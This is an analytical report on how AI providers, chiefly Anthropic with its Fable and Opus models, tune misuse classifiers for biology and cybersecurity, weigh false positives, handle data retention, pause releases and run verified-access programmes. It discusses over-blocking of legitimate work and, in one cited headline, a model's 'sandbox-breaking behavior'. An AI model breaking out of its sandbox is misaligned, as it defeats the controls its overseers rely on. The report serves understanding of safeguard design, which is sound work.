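Anthropic expected its broad biology filter to frustrate legitimate users. It also had its own reason to narrow the filter, because it describes biology and medicine as the field where AI has the most potential to do good, and Fable 5 was of little use there while the filter blocked nearly every question. The retrained classifier it deployed in August cut biology fallbacks across its products by about 85% in testing.

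Anthropic's two summer announcements each covered only one side of the trade-off between detection and false positives. In June, when it had to satisfy the government, Anthropic gave a detection rate for the reported technique but no false-positive rate. In August, when customers wanted fewer interruptions, it gave the reduction in fallbacks but no detection rate for harmful requests. Neither announcement therefore proves that the classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The August work probably improved it, because staff changed the rules and the training data rather than only moving the threshold.

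In September, Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filters too. Developers had been complaining for months about blocks on ordinary work. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions relayed reports that Fable 5's classifiers flagged standard requests about configuring systems and about software that uses language models. Fable 5.1's filters interrupted developers less often, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to search source code for vulnerabilities.

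In June, the government suspended Fable 5 over an Amazon report that showed it finding vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the model returned, Anthropic was advertising similar work as a feature of its successor, Fable 5.1. The overlap is only partial, since the Amazon report also included exploit code and Fable 5.1 still redirects requests about penetration testing. But the change suggests that the safeguards were strict in July partly because of the circumstances of the suspension. Vulnerability searches hadn't become less dangerous over the summer, although other models could increasingly do them too.

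Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters were still stricter than those on the less capable Opus 5, so a security engineer who switches from Opus 5 will have more requests blocked. A critic who compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 instead will conclude that the company gave in to its customers.

### The retreat on data retention

Customers got a clearer concession on the rule requiring Anthropic to keep their Fable conversations for 30 days. Anthropic had admitted in its June statement that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", and Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of it.

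OpenAI then added to the pressure by previewing its more private monitoring system. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which TechRadar covered on 2 September in *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

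Large companies were well placed to win this change. Their lawyers could point to contracts that the rule would break, whereas a developer who complains about a wrong block usually has only a screenshot as evidence. The companies could also switch to OpenAI. Anthropic could satisfy them without raising any threshold because its classifiers still checked every request, and it gave up only some of its ability to investigate misuse afterwards.

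The change took more than five months and required engineering time, but the customers who had objected most could now buy a model they had been unable to use.

### Similar changes at OpenAI and Google

Complaints about OpenAI's safeguards have led to better disclosure more often than to looser filters. After users found in 2025 and 2026 that ChatGPT and Codex were silently switching models, OpenAI made the switches easier to see but kept making them. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5's hidden limits. A notice takes far less time to build than a more accurate classifier, and it doesn't let more requests through.

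OpenAI often launches with stricter policies and adjusts them later, and Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5. Commercial pressure is one explanation for this pattern. Another is that a provider has to allow for more uncertainty at launch, before it has seen how the public uses the new model. After a few weeks of real traffic, the provider can see which harmless requests the classifier wrongly flags and narrow the filter without necessarily accepting more risk.

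Google's researchers, by contrast, made their probes for cyberattacks stricter and accepted more false alarms. They did this because of their own test results, before customers had used the probes. Engineers also adjust thresholds for technical reasons, so a change shortly after a wave of complaints isn't necessarily a response to them.

### Lost customers and lost revenue

If false positives drive customers away, the effect should eventually show in a provider's revenue. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, as it prepared to go public. They contain signs of lost business, but little that can be traced to false positives.

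The most prominent lost customer is the US military. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The dispute was about what Anthropic's rules forbid, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have made no difference. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

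Anthropic also warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It said the suspension of Fable 5 could also damage its reputation and that similar government action could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic gave no figure for the possible losses in either warning.

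Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. The slowdown was smaller in dollars, with quarterly revenue rising by about $6.8 billion and then $5.4 billion. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, perhaps because rivals were cutting their prices. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

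Customer anger alone doesn't explain the timing of revenue growth. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which included the Opus 4.7 complaints and nearly all of the Fable 5 suspension. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so other models must have earned almost all of that quarter's revenue. In the third quarter, Fable 5 was available throughout and its filters became looser, but revenue growth slowed.

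Safeguards may still have held sales back. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Fable's data retention among several likely reasons for the weaker quarter. The others include users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He doesn't separate their effects, and people may have disliked those Opus models for reasons other than their filters.

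Retention is therefore the safeguard with the best evidence of a commercial cost. Anthropic itself acknowledged the cost, and a large customer publicly limited its use. There is ample evidence that wrong blocks annoy users, but no comparable evidence that they reduce revenue. Some lost revenue may not be visible in the totals. A biologist who never subscribes because Fable won't answer her questions doesn't appear as a cancelled account, and a programmer who switches from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 still appears as a paying customer.

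Anthropic has the data to measure the loss. It could compare how much customers with many blocks and similar customers with few blocks spent over the following months. The comparison would need care, because customers with many blocks do different work from everyone else and may leave for reasons unrelated to the blocks.

### The November release pause

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches people's intentions and values. Anthropic may extend the delay if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

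The other delay, the pause on general release, depends directly on filters. Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic develops better internal systems for flagging harm. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the purpose more broadly, as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. In both accounts, the pause lasts until Anthropic judges its safeguards good enough. It covers only new models, so Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month, remains on sale.

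In June, Anthropic had chosen a broad filter over a delay, but it may later have decided that a broad filter would no longer be enough. On the illustrative curve in the previous section, raising the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 1% increases detection only from 97% to 98.4%. If a new model is so dangerous that missing 1.6% of harmful requests is unacceptable, blocking more harmless work hardly helps, and the provider needs a better classifier.

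Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the pause. But Anthropic was under pressure from people who thought it too lax. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, which has little to do with filters, so it is uncertain whether they influenced the pause.

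Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any delay for safety. But some investors may have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. One morning's trading is also weak evidence of how investors would react if the pause lasted a year and a rival took Anthropic's customers.

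Anthropic was better able than most companies to bear the cost of waiting. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Assuming each of those 100 people costs $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million a year, the same as a 1% computing overhead on $10 billion of inference. The work they would otherwise have done on new models may be worth more than their salaries.

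A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November measures went further than he had expected. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them voluntary and unilateral.

### Defenders who turn to open models

One argument against strict cybersecurity filters is that they hinder defenders more than attackers. A hospital's security team that can't get Fable to test its login system may download a weaker open model instead. No provider filters requests to that model or watches for misuse, so criminals can also use it without restriction.

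Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report support part of this argument. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and it belongs to a family of models that the Chinese company Moonshot has published for download. A defender whom Fable blocked from that work could have got the same result from Kimi, and Anthropic would have lost a sale and its chance to monitor the work. An attacker could have switched to Kimi just as easily.

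But if Kimi does the job equally well, a blocked defender only has to switch models. The block does more harm to defenders who need something that only Fable or Mythos can do, because they have to get verified access or do without. The argument is therefore strongest against blocking routine defensive work, where there are many alternatives and the block prevents little harm. It is weaker against blocking the most advanced work, because attackers can't get equivalent help elsewhere either.

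It also assumes that blocked defenders move to open models. The users on the Cursor forum moved to older Claude models, which Anthropic still monitors but which have less troublesome filters. Security professionals may behave differently, especially if their employers already run open models, but complaints about Fable don't show how many have left.

### Competition and weak filters

Other critics fear that competition will make filters too weak. A provider bears only part of the harm from misuse but loses the whole sale when a customer leaves, so it has a reason to block less than the public wants. If one company loosens its filters, its rivals have to do the same or risk losing customers.

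Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a "race to the bottom", but he thinks a leading company can also start a race to the top. He writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

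This seems more likely to work for some safeguards than for others. A company can advertise outside testing or strong protection against theft, and its customers lose nothing. Customers mainly notice a broad filter when it blocks them. They might reward a provider for fewer false positives, as Anthropic assumes in its advertising for Fable 5.1, but few will notice if its filter misses fewer attacks on other people.

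Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that even the standards at Anthropic's "top" are far too low. He argues that the company also encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster by trying to stay ahead so that it can set an example. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. The events of 2026 are consistent with that, since Anthropic put up with months of complaints about Fable 5's filters but also loosened them without publishing how many harmful requests the new versions miss.

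Anthropic's amended prospectus is the clearest evidence that strict enforcement can reduce a provider's income. Customers it identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Much of it may be unrelated to dangerous requests, since the commercial terms also restrict the use of Claude to build competing models. But it means that a provider can lose money by enforcing its rules against actual violators, as well as by flagging customers by mistake. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement may affect its growth, and that it doesn't know when or by how much.

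## Where providers choose to spend on protection

Anthropic uses its most expensive filters for only a few subjects. It makes them strictest on its strongest models and loosens them for customers whose identity and work it has verified. OpenAI does much the same. Both rely on cheaper checks for most other kinds of misuse, and companies that build products on the models may have to buy more filters.

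### Why biology gets more protection than fraud

Anthropic built the classifiers and probes described earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's two-tier system covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fraud gets less attention. Anthropic's July list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block puts fraud, scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets out of scope. Anthropic said separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope topics, but did not say which ones.

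Recorded damage can't explain this order, since Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024 and nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an engineered virus. Anthropic justifies the biology filter by how bad the worst outcome could be and how much the model would help someone cause it. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else. A scammer gains much less from the model, since any downloadable model can write a fake invoice.

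The earlier cost rule gives very different cut-offs for the two. Suppose answering a scammer leads to $200 of losses, but 99 in 100 scammers would get the same text elsewhere. Blocking a scammer then prevents $2 of harm on average. If a wrong block costs $1, the provider should refuse only when the chance of fraud is above one in three. With $10,000 of preventable harm, the cut-off was one in 10,000.

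The law has its clearest effect on child sexual abuse material, which US providers must report when they find it. Checking for this material usually takes little compute, though, because most of Anthropic's reports come from matching digital fingerprints. Laws on catastrophic risk are less specific. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but doesn't require them to run a classifier on biology questions.

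Providers seem to pay for a filter because of the damage it could prevent. Difficulty of detection affects the filter's price more than the decision to build it. Biological misuse is hard to detect because useful research can look like weapons work. To develop captopril, a blood-pressure drug, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Fraud is also hard to detect, since a landlord's rent reminder and a scammer's may be identical, but providers haven't built an equally elaborate filter for it.

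The subject with the broadest filter doesn't necessarily produce the most blocks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity must have made up about three-quarters of them on Fable 5.1, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. That may be because many more of Anthropic's customers write software than study viruses.

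### Filters that protect the provider's business

Two of Anthropic's filters, one for reasoning extraction and one for frontier-model development, guard against competitors. The second covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and distributed training systems.

There is a safety argument for both filters. A rival that trained on Claude's reasoning could end up with a similar model that has none of Claude's filters, and a company that used Fable to build stronger models might take less care with them. But Anthropic bases the second filter on its commercial terms.

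The filter's placement doesn't show whether its purpose is purely commercial. The terms apply to every Claude model, but Opus 5.5 and the Fable models have the filter and Opus 5 doesn't. A company that only wanted to enforce its terms might put the filter on all of them. But rivals gain little from a weaker model's help, so a purely commercial filter might also cover only the strongest models.

Anthropic responds more severely to attempts to copy its models' reasoning than to many requests that look dangerous. If a virologist's request is blocked on Opus 5.5, Opus 5 answers it instead, but a request flagged for reasoning extraction gets no answer. One reason may be that a rival could also use a second Claude model's reasoning, so switching models wouldn't prevent the copying.

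These filters compete with the others for staff and for users' patience. The classifier experts who work on them could presumably work on the biology filter instead. Anthropic doesn't say how it divides their time, so outsiders can't tell how much of what it calls safeguards spending protects the public rather than its sales.

### Stricter filters on stronger models

Anthropic sets filters separately for each model and subject, based on what the model can do. The table compares three models using Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the matching help page for Fable.

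| Filter | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Sends exploit writing, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs to Opus 4.8 | Same as Opus 5 | Sends offensive techniques to Opus 4.8, with a wider safety margin than Opus 5 |
| Biology | Similar safeguards to Opus 4.8, with no fallback | Sends virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5 | Sends the same subjects and drug design to Opus 5 |
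| Building rival models | None | Sends a small set of tasks to Opus 5 | Sends a small set of tasks to an Opus model |
| Copying the model's reasoning | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, also has classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's servers don't automatically send declined requests to another model, so developers have to set up a fallback themselves.

Anthropic based the biology safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on each model's capabilities. It judged that Opus 5 was less able than Fable 5 to carry out long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it left the safeguards much as they had been on Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was better at biology, so Anthropic gave it a filter like Fable 5's.

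Results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* support that decision. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 also rediscovered more known software vulnerabilities (81.3% against 78.3%). On these two tests, the rule gives no reason to protect Opus 5.5 less strictly than Fable 5.1.

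The rule also saves money, because it puts the most elaborate filters on models that are already expensive to run. That saving will shrink as small models improve, because today's Fable filters would add proportionally more to the cost of running a future Haiku.

OpenAI also varies its safeguards by model. It monitors activations on the two larger GPT-5.6 models but not on the small one, Luna. On its later models, the main published difference is who can get looser cybersecurity safeguards. Security staff with basic approval get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but they need a higher tier to get looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend looser safeguards on the original Astra to the basic tier, so some of these limits may be temporary.

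Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Google plans stronger protection for models that reach them. For more ordinary harms, Google's Gemini API in 2025 offered adjustable filters covering harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Developers could turn these filters off, but protections against child abuse material stayed on. This leaves much of the choice about false positives to developers, who know whether their product is, for example, a tutor for children or an assistant for crime novelists.

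### Verified access for security staff and biologists

A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, so even a better classifier cannot always distinguish them. A verified-access programme instead checks who is asking and gives approved users a model with fewer blocks.

Anthropic says the cautious safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* announced three tiers of looser safeguards in October 2026. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and a model trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. The programme is now called Daybreak.

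| Tier | Main work it covers | Can individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Yes, on a paid plan |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and imitating attackers | No |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Yes, on a paid plan with a hardware security key |
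| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | No |

Anthropic's third tier, Specialized Access, is for organisations that the company reviews in depth with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for companies that secure critical software, move into this tier.

Applicants to Anthropic submit details about themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and confirm that certain security controls are in place. Anthropic says in *Cyber Verification Program* that it aims to reply within seven business days, although the reply may be a request for more information. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. A security team that wants help during a break-in therefore has to apply weeks before it happens.

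OpenAI asks organisations about their security abilities and the work they want to do. Individuals must be at least 18, prove their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI's guide gives no target time for a decision, and approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on for the request.

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. While Anthropic was setting up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, it told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus-class models. It also offered possible exemptions to rare-disease projects that had won its grants and might trigger the biology classifiers. The verification programme now gives verified organisations access to Mythos for their own research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI reviews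 their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

Anthropic charges the same per token for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so approved users don't pay more. The additional burdens on them are paperwork, security controls and, by default, 30 days of data retention.

### How sorting users changes the base rate

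Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests a day for help with penetration testing, and 100 of them come from criminals. At the earlier prices of $1 for a wrong block and $10,000 for a harmful answer, blocking a request is worthwhile if its chance of being harmful is above about one in 10,000. Each of these requests has a one in 1,000 chance, so the provider should block them all.

Now suppose that the users behind 60,000 of the requests pass an identity check, and only one of those requests is harmful.

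| Group | Requests a day | Harmful | Cost of blocking all | Cost of answering all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unsorted | 100,000 | 100 | $99,900 | $1,000,000 | Block |
| Verified | 60,000 | 1 | $59,999 | $10,000 | Answer |
| Unverified | 40,000 | 99 | $39,901 | $990,000 | Block |

The provider can answer the verified group's requests and save about $50,000 a day without improving its classifier. But most of the honest users have left the unverified group, which has raised that group's base rate of misuse from one in 1,000 to about one in 400. An honest tester who can't get verified therefore has a weaker claim to an exception than before.

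The benefit also depends on keeping criminals out. Five more harmful requests a day would bring the verified group back to roughly the point where blocking and answering cost the same. One thief with a stolen password could send that many in a few minutes, which is a good reason for the security requirements. OpenAI requires hardware keys because a thief can't copy them remotely. Anthropic customers with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

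More capable models need a verified group that sends a lower share of harmful requests. If the same harmful request did $100,000 of damage with a stronger model's help, answering the group's requests would cost $100,000 a day and blocking them would cost $60,000. The provider could then keep the filter or admit fewer people. Both companies admit fewer people to their upper tiers.

Providers can also sort users less formally. Anthropic is working on using "account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks on its Opus models. It can also limit the tool instead of the user. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Because these customers can only run scans, they have fewer ways to misuse the model than customers who can enter any prompt.

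### Who can't get verified

A freelance penetration tester has the most trouble, because her ordinary work triggers the filters and neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers it. She can get help analysing malware, but her clients may be hiring her for other work.

The rules for this kind of work seem to have narrowed in October. In a September approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. New applicants now need Red Team Access for penetration testing, while existing members keep their old access for the models they already use.

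Anthropic's treatment of malware analysis has also changed. In July, it listed taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to block. By October, it warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals to apply for access.

Anthropic also considers the country an organisation operates in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved companies need a second approval before their staff can use the model to do security work for clients, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that clients would operate themselves, such as automated scanners.

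OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed identity check. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individual users' access, asked them to apply again and apologised. This was a different kind of false positive because it affected all their security work at once.

### What customers pay for their own filters

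The price of Claude and ChatGPT includes the cost of their built-in filters, so every customer helps pay for them, even a law firm whose staff never ask about viruses. This makes sense for weapons filters because the people they protect aren't customers. A company will buy a filter to keep insults out of its shopping assistant, but it has little reason to pay for one that prevents a stranger's attack on a water system.

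Cloud companies sell filters for the harms that customers worry about, such as hate speech, sexual content and attempts to manipulate the model. Amazon sells Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety and Google sells Model Armor. OpenAI offers a moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can call for free.

The table uses 2025 list prices and assumes each exchange has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, about 10,000 characters in total. A million such exchanges cost $36,000 at Fable 5.2's prices and $4,500 with a small model at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which were Claude Haiku 4.5's launch prices.

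| Filter | List price | Cost per million exchanges | Share of Fable 5.2's cost | Share of small model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, content filter only | $0.15 per 1,000 blocks of text | $1,500 | 4% | 33% |
| Microsoft, text | $0.38 per 1,000 blocks of text | $3,800 | 11% | 84% |
| Google | $0.10 per million tokens | $250 | 0.7% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | Free | $0 | 0% | 0% |

A block of text here means up to 1,000 characters. Amazon charges separately for some other checks, such as one against a list of forbidden topics. Google charged nothing for the first two million tokens each month.

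Any of these filters is a modest expense for a customer of a top model, but for a customer of a small model the filter can cost nearly as much as the answer. Falling model prices make the difference more noticeable. In September, Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same million exchanges would have cost $45,000.

In a long conversation, the cost of a filter depends heavily on how much of the text it rereads. In the earlier example of a 200,000-token conversation, Fable 5.2 read the stored text at a steep discount, and the whole turn cost 12.8 cents. Having an Amazon filter reread everything would cost about 12.2 cents, almost doubling the bill. Sending it only the new message and the answer would cost less than a fifth of a cent. Part of that saving comes from a less thorough check, since the filter could miss an attack spread over many messages.

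A built-in filter with a 1% computing overhead would add at most $360 to the $36,000, even if the model's entire price went on computing. That is close to Google's $250. Anthropic's filter has the harder job of recognising disguised weapons work, but unlike outside filters, it can reuse the model's own activations.

### Smaller providers

A small company that hosts a downloadable model has to choose between buying filters, running free ones and doing without. Amazon's filter costs $1,500 per million exchanges. At that price, the company would need to serve 200 million exchanges a year, or about 550,000 a day, before the filter cost as much as an engineer at $300,000 a year. Running a small classifier like the ones Majhi and colleagues tested would add little to the company's costs.

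Below that volume, buying a filter is cheaper, but the general filters on sale can't replace a specialised biology or cybersecurity classifier. The company could avoid training its own classifier by downloading gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open model that checks text against a written policy. It would still need a policy that separates vaccine research from weapons research, and Anthropic took several weeks to narrow Fable 5's biology filter.

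A small provider may still have a serious danger to guard against. Anyone with enough processors can host an open model such as Kimi, which matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so a company with ten employees may offer some of the same capabilities as Anthropic without its safeguards staff. Matching safeguards to capability would require both companies to spend similar amounts, which only Anthropic could afford.

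### Staff, credits and free scans

There is little public data on safeguard budgets. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5, but didn't say how many there were before. At an assumed cost of $1 million per person per year, doubling a team of 10 would add $10 million a year, and doubling a team of 100 would add $100 million.

Providers spend some of the money on defenders instead of filters. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it set aside $10 million in API credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, according to daily.dev. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value because its prices are higher than the cost of running the models.

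Anthropic (2026) announced a Cyber Mission in October that offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It also sends engineers to work with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Repairing a flaw in widely used software also closes it to attackers who use other models, whom a filter on Claude would not stop.

A scan that finds a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed the flaw, written a patch and installed it. Anthropic acknowledges that its Glasswing partners have found many vulnerabilities but have not yet reduced the risk enough. Open-source projects run by a few volunteers may benefit more from money for repairs than from another list of flaws.
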